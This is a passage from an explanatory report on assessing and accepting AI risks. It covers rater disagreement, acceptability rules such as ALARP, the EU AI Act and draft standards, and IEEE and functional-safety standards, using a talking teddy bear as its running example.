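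Databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They searched a database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one conversation each, and twelve for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations in total. A few of the 2025 entries each cover many people, and one of these draws on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Much of the increase may therefore reflect what people published rather than any change in the chatbots.

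Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A toymaker could apply the same rule when estimating the risk of emotional dependence.

Even with good data, there would be no agreed unit for comparing different kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If the first two were equivalent, a life would be worth $100,000, far less than US regulators assume when they assess safety rules. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as a hundred million deaths. The toymaker faces the same problem on a smaller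 scale when it asks how many leaked recordings are as bad as one burned hand.

Schemes that engineers designed for sudden harms are poor at rating slow ones. The AI company that scores hazards from 1 to 64 calculates severity by adding a hazard's duration to its speed of onset, so a gradual hazard gets a lower score. That makes some sense for a machine, because an operator has time to react. But Joan lost her friends because the change was too slow for anybody to react. The formula, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it, also has no term for how badly anyone is hurt.

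Averages can hide harm to a particular group. Suppose 1,000 children try the bear and 50 of them have a speech impairment. The bear keeps misunderstanding these 50, and 20 of them cry. The likelihood of this harm is 2 per cent among all the children, which is low in the matrix above, but 40 per cent among those with an impairment, which is medium. The Council of Europe's guide therefore includes a question about what proportion of each group a system affects.

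### Whether raters agree

If two competent people rate the same hazard differently, the result depends on whom the company asked. Several recent studies have tested how closely raters agree on related tasks.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. They all used the same rubric, which had eight factors covering safety and quality. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable value. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most, and least about attention deficit disorder.

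The disagreement does not seem to come from carelessness. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each gave coherent reasons. They variously emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural background. Averaging would not settle such a dispute. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 reflects neither view. There were only three raters, and they judged replies rather than the likelihood and severity of a hazard. But a team rating what a bear might say to an unhappy child would be making much the same kind of judgement.

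*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 AI incidents involving children and reports how well the researchers agreed with each other on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and on whether an incident belonged among the worst cases.

Agreement was much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which examined security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight people answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers worked out the severity band from their answers. The band matched the one from an earlier rater in 111 of 120 cases. Narrow questions probably helped, since nobody had to choose directly between "medium" and "high". But the psychiatrists had a detailed rubric too, so the subject must also matter. Security specialists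 can largely agree on how an attack works, whereas the psychiatrists disagreed about what good care is. Even when raters agree, they can all be wrong, particularly if the rubric omits something.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues suggests that this does happen. They asked 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT database over three rounds, and showed them each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. The experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, the heading that covers Joan's case, only 20th for severity, but it came eighth when they named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not fully capture. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, property and democratic norms, but had no separate heading for psychological harm.

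### Estimating AI risks in numbers

Some researchers have responded to these problems by asking for better numbers. Saeri and colleagues had each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so that the experts could express doubt instead of choosing one level. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. They disagreed most about these extreme outcomes. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. The experts had no record as forecasters, and people who worry about AI may be keener to answer such a survey, so the percentages are best read as a summary of what these experts believe.

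*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates separate factors, such as the damage per attack, and combines them into an expected annual harm. A critic can dispute one factor at a time, which is hard to do with a single rating of "high". Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one type of attack, ransomware against smaller businesses, and language models simulated the expert panel for the rest. The paper acknowledges that an expected value can be a poor guide when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a certain amount.

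*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods, in which a team starts with an expert's estimate and revises it as test results come in. For harmful speech, a toymaker can produce those results itself. Suppose it runs 1,000 realistic hour-long conversations and the bear says nothing unsuitable in any of them. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If 100,000 children each had one such conversation a day, up to 300 conversations a day could go wrong. A company with a working prototype could replace these invented numbers with its own. No such test exists for a slower harm, such as a friendship that fades over a year.

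### Scores or written reasons

The practical case for scoring is strong. A team with fifty hazards has to decide which to address first, and if it doesn't score them, it will still choose an order but won't record why.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the European Commission has not specified any method for calculating the risk of an AI system. In some cases, the Act lets a company decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the strictest duties. If the company also chooses how to calculate the risk, it can adjust the measurement until the system falls into a lower class, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". With a risk matrix, changing a likelihood from 0.51 to 0.49 can be enough.

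Written reasons are harder than scores to adjust without anyone noticing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers for the US Department of Defense back each claim about a system with an explicit argument and evidence, so that testers, operators and senior officials can all see what the claim rests on. A likelihood score usually rests on an argument too. Assessors assign it from evidence, judgement and experience rather than calculating it statistically, as *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains. If they write down only the score, nobody can check the judgement. But a fluent writer can make a bad decision sound reasonable, and assessors can't sort written reasons by the size of the risk as they can scores.

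A toymaker can get most of the benefit of both by rating severity and likelihood separately and giving a reason for each. Its entry for one hazard might read: "Child tells the bear about bullying instead of telling her parents. Severity: serious, because nobody steps in. Likelihood: between 1 and 20 in 100, from interviews with twelve families. The nursery teacher thinks this is too low." The team can then sort the list by severity first, an approach that Gasiola and colleagues also find implied in the AI Act. The battery fire then ranks above the pestering, and the child not telling her parents about bullying ranks above her crying. Sorting this way would also keep an almost impossible disaster at the top of the list, so the team still has to read the likelihoods before it spends any money.

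## Deciding which risks are acceptable

Once a toymaker has rated the hazards of its robot teddy bear, it has to decide which risks are low enough to leave as they are. The ratings alone are not enough to decide this, because two parents may agree that the bear says something unsuitable in one conversation out of 10,000 but disagree about whether that is good enough for a toy. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from two of Europe's official standards bodies, defines an acceptable risk as a level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". A team cannot look up those values, so in practice it needs a rule for deciding which risks to accept.

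### Four rules for accepting a risk

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

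Suppose the toymaker sells 100,000 bears and could fit each with a better battery cover for €2. The covers would cost €200,000 and prevent one fire, which the company values at €100,000 in injury and damage. If it only compared costs with benefits, it would leave the covers out. Under ALARP it should probably fit them, since a cost of twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. Nobody has fixed the exact ratio, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets outer limits on the risk itself. For members of the public, it generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies mainly to risks between these limits.

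The ALARP principle, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", pushes companies to keep improving, because a precaution that was too expensive last year may be affordable today. It works less well when nobody can quantify the harm, as when a child confides in a toy bear instead of her parents. It also doesn't address whether a product should be sold at all, so a company could comply while selling a pointless and rather harmful toy, provided it had reduced every risk as far as practicable.

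Another rule is that a new system should do no worse than what it replaces. French railway engineers call this GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". The rule is attractive because people already live with the old system, so nobody has to agree on how much risk is tolerable in general. But the result depends on which old system the assessor picks. A chatbot bear that can tell a child where to find matches looks risky beside an ordinary teddy bear, but may look quite good beside a tablet full of unsupervised videos. Joan's care robot is better company than an empty flat, but worse than the daily care visits that the council cut after she got it.

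An assessor can also weigh a risk against the benefits. European law on medical devices works this way, and surgeons accept dangerous implants because some patients would be worse off without them. This seems right for toys too, up to a point. A toy bear that helps a child with a speech impairment practise talking could justify more risk than one that tells jokes. But the benefits may go to somebody else, such as the toymaker, so a team should at least list the benefits to the people at risk separately from the benefits to anyone else.

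The last rule is that some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) applies this rule to human rights and human values, and calls for regulators to enforce them as inviolable "red lines". It accepts that perfect technical mitigation is impossible but argues that clear red lines are achievable. The rule protects people who would lose out in a calculation of total benefits, and it is harder to manipulate than a score.

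Taken literally, a requirement that no child ever be distressed would rule out every talking toy, just as a right against any chance of harm would rule out driving. Absolute requirements work better when they apply to what designers intend or knowingly allow. For example, a toymaker can follow a rule that a talking bear never uses a child's affection to sell her anything, and an outsider can check compliance.

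### Automated vehicles: fewer deaths, but more pedestrians among them

Comparing a new system with the old one sounds simple until the risk moves from one group to another. Suppose a country replaces its human drivers with automated vehicles, and people travel as much as before. These are invented yearly deaths:

| | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 30 | 40 | +10 |
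| Everyone else | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

Total deaths fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths rise by a third. An assessor would therefore approve the vehicles if they looked only at the total, but not if they looked at each group.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. It held that authorities may license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. The invented vehicles pass that test. But the commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, and said that the people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. That rule was written for a crash in which the car can only choose whom to hit, so it is unclear whether it extends to yearly statistics. In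 its reasoning, the commission thought that programming cars to minimise victims could be justified at least where it lowered the risk to every road user equally, but the invented vehicles do not lower everyone's risk equally.

An expert group that advised the European Commission was more direct in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It said automated vehicles should reduce physical harm overall, or at least not increase it, and no category of road user should face more risk than from conventional driving. The vehicles fail that standard because of the ten extra pedestrians. The group also wanted designers to consider correcting existing inequalities, since pedestrians and cyclists suffer a lot of harm relative to the danger they pose to others.

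Legislators have mostly written rules about total harm. Under the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, with one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. If the invented vehicles drive 800 million hours a year, their 80 deaths meet that figure exactly, and would do so even if all 80 were pedestrians. Germany put one of its commission's rules into law in 2021, barring cars from weighing people's lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. That law doesn't address the invented vehicles' extra pedestrian deaths, because they don't result from any such weighing.

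Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet can meet the second aim without meeting the first. The 100 deaths in the table include those that drunk, tired and speeding drivers caused. If there would have been only 60 deaths had every driver been careful and competent, a fleet that causes 80 makes the roads safer but is less safe than those drivers.

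Rejecting the hypothetical vehicles would mean a net 20 more deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, but approving them would mean extra deaths among people who did not choose them. The sensible first step is for the regulator to ask for a different design. If slower driving in towns cut pedestrian deaths to 29 and raised other deaths to 43, the total would be 72 and no group in the table would be worse off than before. If no such design existed, the regulator could still approve the vehicles for motorways, where there are few pedestrians. Only after trying these options would it have to choose between fewer deaths overall and fairness to people who did not choose the vehicles, and reasonable people will disagree about that choice.

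One year of figures would not be enough to show that the dilemma exists. If deaths are independent of each other, the difference between two yearly counts has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum. For pedestrians that is √70, about 8.4, so a rise of 10 could easily be chance. The fall of 20 in total deaths, with a standard deviation of about 13.4, could also be chance. After five years at the same rates, there would be 200 pedestrian deaths instead of 150, a difference of 2.7 standard deviations, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

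For most products, the rules probably work best in this order. A team can start with the risks it would refuse outright, because these need no calculation. It can then check whether any group would be worse off than under the realistic alternative, reduce the remaining risks as far as practicable, and weigh benefits last. Teams that weigh benefits first tend to excuse harms that a small design change would have removed.

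### Acceptability in the EU's AI Act

The EU has made some of these judgements in advance, by law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates:

| Level | What the Act does | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Social scoring; emotion recognition in schools and workplaces | February 2025 (eight bans); 2 December 2026 (the ninth) |
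| High | Requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and more | Scoring exams; sorting job applications; judging creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Limited | Requires transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some existing generators |
| Minimal | Adds no new duties | Spam filters | – |

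The ninth ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which their code of practice spells out.

Several of the bans at the top level involve some weighing. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, point out that the ban on social scoring applies only if the resulting treatment is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for certain purposes, such as finding a victim or preventing an imminent attack, if a court or independent authority approves. Emotion recognition is banned in schools but allowed in almost all other settings.

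That last boundary means a teddy bear may infer a child's mood from the sound of her voice in her bedroom, but not in her classroom. In her bedroom, the bear would be a high-risk system because emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Without that function, it would be high-risk only if toy law requires an independent body to check it and its AI is either a safety component or the toy itself. Otherwise, the toymaker's main duty under the Act is to make clear that the bear is a machine, unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a four-year-old. The Act's bans still apply at every risk level, including the ban on exploiting a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

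For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to judge which risks are acceptable. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged acceptable". The overall risk needs its own judgement because small risks add up. If a toy bear has 50 independent hazards and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming a given child in a year, every one may look acceptable, but the chance that at least one harms the child is nearly 5 per cent.

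The Act does not define "acceptable". The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) thought this unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's version, which introduced reasonableness. Legislators then dropped "as far as possible" but did not add reasonableness to the test for accepting a risk. The Act now requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and it uses the word "acceptable" without qualification.

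Lawyers have since been filling the gap. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the phrase to ALARP, precaution and proportionality. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which would make it harder to justify a risky system by its usefulness. A provider that follows ALARP therefore has a respectable argument, though the question is not settled.

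Smuha and Yeung also find Article 9(3) ambiguous, because it limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A careless provider could conclude that it may ignore a risk it cannot reduce. But the Act's purpose suggests that a system with an unacceptable risk nobody can reduce should stay off the market. The second reading is surely better, since the first would reward a company for building something it could not make safe.

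Smuha and Yeung are more troubled that the provider judges which risks are acceptable, since the people who would suffer the harm might judge it quite differently. Most providers of the listed high-risk systems can also certify themselves without an outside check. Smuha and Yeung cite a comparison of toy safety by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, which found that over two years recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU, where toymakers assess their own products, as in the United States, where independent laboratories test them. Recalls include only the dangerous toys that somebody catches, so busier inspectors in Europe could explain part of the gap, but it is large enough that anyone who lets toymakers decide what is acceptable ought to have an explanation for it.

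### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who could be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain.

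Under the Act, this duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. An ordinary employer that sorts job applications with AI does not have it. The text therefore supports Oxford Law Blogs (2025), which describes the organisations with this duty as a narrow class, over *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), which predicts that the duty will cover most users of high-risk systems.

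This duty was meant for systems like Avola, the Dutch program that advises caseworkers on welfare claims. If Joan's council were in the EU and used AI to decide which pensioners could manage with fewer care visits, the duty would apply to it too. Buying Joan a robot and then sending fewer carers would not by itself trigger the duty, unless the robot were high-risk.

Under Article 27, the organisation must send the results of its assessment to the authorities, but no level of risk automatically stops it from going ahead. Smuha and Yeung expect the exercise to become box-ticking, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to help organisations comply in a simplified way. They may be right, though a form can still be useful if it leads an organisation to consider a question that nobody had raised with it before.

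The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved the package in mid-June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and the EU has only gained time.

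### The European standard that leaves the level open

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

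prEN 18228, the draft with which this section began, is the standard that deals with acceptable risk. It went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the closing date of the German consultation. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply, which leaves little room for delay given the project's history. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the first round of voting and comments goes well. They would then deal with the comments in the next edition, so a company could spend its first years following a text with known faults.

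The draft standard *AI Risk Management* requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is partly reasonable, since no single limit could suit both exam software and a surgical robot. But two toymakers could both follow the standard and still set very different limits for similar toy bears.

The draft does improve on older standards in what it counts as harm. It explicitly excludes risks to the organisation, which avoids the problem with ISO 31000. Harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person never notices and loses nothing. In the draft's example, reading someone's personal information without consent interferes with their privacy, whatever happens afterwards. The draft treats everyone under 18 as vulnerable. It also describes consulting affected people, or groups that represent them, as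 useful for setting the criteria.

As with machinery, a company that follows the official standard can presume it complies with the law, so the people who write the standard have considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions, and that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

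### Whether rights can be managed like machine hazards

Smuha and Yeung's deeper objection is that engineers know what a risk to health is, but it is unclear what a "risk to fundamental rights" is or how a software company would decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* makes a related point about the CE mark, which manufacturers put on toys and machines to declare that they meet EU rules. Until the AI Act, nobody had used the mark to declare that a product respects fundamental rights.

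A toy bear that sends every bedroom conversation to the company's servers without the families' proper agreement interferes with the child's privacy in every home, every day. The interference is certain, so there is no probability to estimate. Its severity in any one home may look slight, and a risk matrix could easily rate it "medium". But that rating does not take into account whether the company has a good enough reason to make the recordings, which is the more useful thing to assess.

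The usual reply is that rights are not all-or-nothing and courts weigh them constantly. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights if they are proportionate and respect the essence of the right, as *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* notes. Judges normally ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. *AI Risk Management* likewise separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to limit under certain conditions, and it has an annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights.

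This reply refutes the claim that nobody can ever weigh a right, but it is a much weaker defence of letting a toymaker do the weighing. A judge is independent, hears the person whose right is at stake and publishes reasons that a higher court can overturn. The toymaker has a product to sell and records its reasons in a file that few people will read. A court also asks whether an intrusion is necessary before weighing it, and can stop there if it finds a less intrusive way to achieve the aim, however small the intrusion. Someone using a risk matrix may see a low score and never ask whether the recordings were necessary.

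A team can ask the same questions as the judges. For the recordings, it would first ask what they are for. If the purpose is to improve speech recognition, it would then ask whether recordings from adult volunteers, or from families who had agreed to take part, would do as well. If they would, the company should stop recording the other children, whatever the severity score.

Companies also need practical help with this kind of question. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) describes practical guidance as much needed and warns that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

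### "Beyond risk framing" and safety first

Some critics would rather stop thinking in terms of risk at all. IEEE's Global Initiative 2.0 plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which IEEE says is meant to inspire a shift from "merely mitigating risks" to building a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design" into AI from the outset. In October 2026 IEEE's website still described the report as future work, and there is no sign that it has appeared, so for now it can be judged only from a paragraph about its aims.

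In June 2023, IEEE's standards arm expressed "deep concern" that current AI was "far from mature and trustworthy", and feared that flawed systems would become part of daily life before the safeguards existed (IEEE SA, 2023). If a company assesses risks only after building the product, the assessment tends to become a list of fixes. For example, a toymaker that has already signed a contract for a chatbot to put in a teddy bear will look for better filters, and is unlikely to ask whether the toy needs a chatbot.

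Putting safety first still requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable, because safety engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Somebody who wants to know whether a teddy bear is safe has to make that judgement, since even an ordinary bear carries some risk, such as eyes that a baby can swallow.

Perhaps IEEE means that safety should outrank other aims. ISO 12100 already gives safety this priority, and machine designers still have to judge when a machine is safe enough. The principle would have more effect if it shifted the burden of proof, so that a product stayed off the market until its maker had shown an outsider that it was safe. Europe regulates medicines this way, and Smuha and Yeung contrast this with the AI Act, under which regulators mostly step in after a product is on the market. The officials who approve a medicine still weigh its benefits against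 its side effects. This is the same kind of judgement a toymaker makes under Article 9, but the officials make it earlier, with more evidence and no financial interest in the answer. Shifting the burden of proof would therefore be an improvement, and it is the most useful change the report could argue for.

Other parts of IEEE also still use risk framing. In September 2023, the same year the Global Initiative decided to challenge that approach, IEEE approved P3396, its project for a recommended practice on AI risk and safety.

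The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice, and that it brings along habits from the fields where regulators first used this approach. Regulators then tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. The approach works best for measurable harms, and it can make political decisions look technical. It also usually does nothing for people already harmed, whereas through a lawsuit they can be compensated and the company can learn something about its product.

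Much of this applies to the assessments of talking toys. When a standards committee leaves "acceptable" undefined and an engineer defines it, a political question becomes a technical one, and the families affected may never learn that anyone considered it. Kaminski's point about repair also applies to "Safety by Design", since improving the design of a chatbot bear doesn't settle whether a toy bear should contain a chatbot at all.

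Her complaint that risk regulation rarely considers doing without a technology applies less to the AI Act, which bans nine practices outright, or to New York, where legislators considered doing without chatbot toys and banned their sale. It does apply to most assessment forms, which have boxes for likelihood, severity and mitigation but none for leaving something out. A toymaker can add a box beside each risk it accepts, to record what would happen if the bear lacked the function that causes the risk. For harmful speech, the alternative is a bear that plays recorded stories, and the company would have to explain in writing why a five-year-old needs more than that.

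## Reducing risks and showing that they have been reduced

A toymaker that judges a risk too high must reduce it and then convince someone else that it has done so. Machinery engineers follow a fixed order when reducing risks and have an established way of documenting the reduction. Both methods are useful for a robot teddy bear, although some of its ethical hazards are hard to address with them.

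### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100 puts design changes first, safeguards second and "information for use", such as warnings and manuals, last. The order reflects how each kind of measure can fail. A robot arm that is too weak to break a bone stays that way however busy the workers are. A light curtain can break, or a hurried worker can bypass it. A warning works only if somebody notices it, believes it and acts on it.

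The measures that Winfield and Winkle proposed for RoboTED fall into all three groups:

| Kind of measure | For the bear | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Remove the child minder; replace the lithium-ion battery; write no lines that suggest feelings | Very little after the sale |
| Safeguard | Encrypt the recordings; delete them straight after use; end play with a "sleep" function | The safeguard works and nobody gets round it |
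| Information | Make a sound while crawling; announce that parents are listening | Somebody notices and understands |

Encryption ranks only second, because the recordings still exist and someone with a stolen password may be able to open them. A bear without a camera would have no pictures to steal, and a parent could type in the child's name instead of having the bear recognise her face.

The rule against talk of feelings is a design measure if people write every line the bear says, because they can leave such talk out. If a chatbot composes the lines, the toymaker can only instruct the model and filter its replies, so the rule is a safeguard and can fail in the middle of a conversation.

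For some ethical hazards, makers can do little except inform people. Purrble's makers cannot control whether classmates bully a child for owning one or whether parents use the toy as a quick fix, so they can only explain these problems to families and teachers. Attachment is harder to address, because children confided in teddy bears long before toys could talk. Designers can stop a talking bear from encouraging attachment, but a bear that no child could grow fond of would fail as a toy. The remaining measure is advice to parents, which leaves the safety of a five-year-old who cannot read the manual dependent on an adult who may not have read it.

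### Transparency, bias and failing safely

IEEE 7001 shows how a vague ethical principle can become something an outsider can check. IEEE published it as a full standard after Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, had described the draft. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the person receiving it. It then names five groups who need such information: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most anyone could achieve. Two of the scales, in the shortened version for robots, look like this:

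| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive simulation | A log keeps time-stamped sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
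| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No definition | Designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

An assessor only has to decide whether each feature is present. Winfield and colleagues assessed RoboTED this way, assuming that the designers had added the data recorder. The bear reached level 2 for every group except the general public, for which it reached level 1 because it announces that it is a robot.

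These scores measure the information available to people, not the risk they face. RoboTED reaches level 1 for users because its manual warns parents about addiction, deception and over-trust, and it would reach that level even if no parent read it. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want companies to publish the level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment, so a toymaker cannot use the standard as a substitute for one.

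Most robots in 2021 could not meet Level 3 for users. A chatbot can now answer "why did you just do that?" fluently, but the draft accepts only honest information, and the answer may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people too confident in a system. With a toy, a full explanation of the bear's behaviour could reveal something private that the child had told it.

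IEEE 7003, the bias standard from 2024, deals with systems that treat some groups worse than others. Developers keep a "bias profile", a running record of who the system could affect, how well the data represents those people, and what tests have found. The bear's profile could show how often it misunderstands children with a speech impairment. The standard describes a process but does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

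Bias can also threaten physical safety. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, cite evidence that standard vision models detect light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. The cause could be the training data or how a developer chose to score the model. In a driverless car, this bias could kill someone, so it belongs in both safety engineers' and ethicists' assessments.

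IEEE 7009, also from 2024, covers fail-safe design, in which a system that goes wrong should end up in a state that does little harm. The project aimed to give developers ways to measure, test and certify how well a system does this, on a scale from weak to strong. Designers first have to work out what that state is. If the bear loses contact with its filter, it could switch to recorded stories instead of chatting unfiltered. Joan's robot could also stop chatting, but it should keep reminding her to take her tablets.

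### Why learned components fit functional safety badly

Engineers use the term "functional safety" for the parts of a machine that must work to keep people safe, such as the light curtain that stops a robot arm. IEC 61508, the general standard, sorts the safety functions these parts perform into four integrity levels. For a function in frequent or constant use, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 allows at most one per 100 million hours.

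Engineers can work towards such figures for hardware because they can measure how often components fail. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for it, which become stricter at higher levels. Many of these methods check that the program meets its specification.

A learned component rarely has a specification of that kind. Nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, so developers train a model on examples. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most conventional methods assume engineers can state the requirements completely and precisely before the system goes into operation, and that the requirements then stay fixed. A system that keeps learning in operation breaks both assumptions.

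Testing could in principle replace a specification, but it can take a discouragingly long time. By the statistical rule behind the toymaker's 1,000 clean conversations, showing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of running without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel could do this in less than two weeks, but would need 34 years to show that the system meets level 4. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the developer has to restart the count whenever it retrains the model.

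Realistic testing proved hard in a small British and Japanese project. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests on a golf cart that used a learned vision model to detect people and vehicles. In a laboratory, the cart ran on rollers in front of a panel with a picture of a car on it. The model often classified the panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the car, and sometimes took other equipment for a "fridge". These errors had not appeared in the fully virtual tests, but the timing of those tests varied from run to run. If a result changed after an update, the engineers could not be sure that the update was the reason. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that many of their problems had nothing to do with machine learning but still made even good test results hard to trust.

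ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, treats a hazard as the result of a malfunction. But a vision model that misses a pedestrian in unusual light may be working as its developers built it. ISO 21448 covers cases like this, in which a system does harm because its intended abilities are inadequate.

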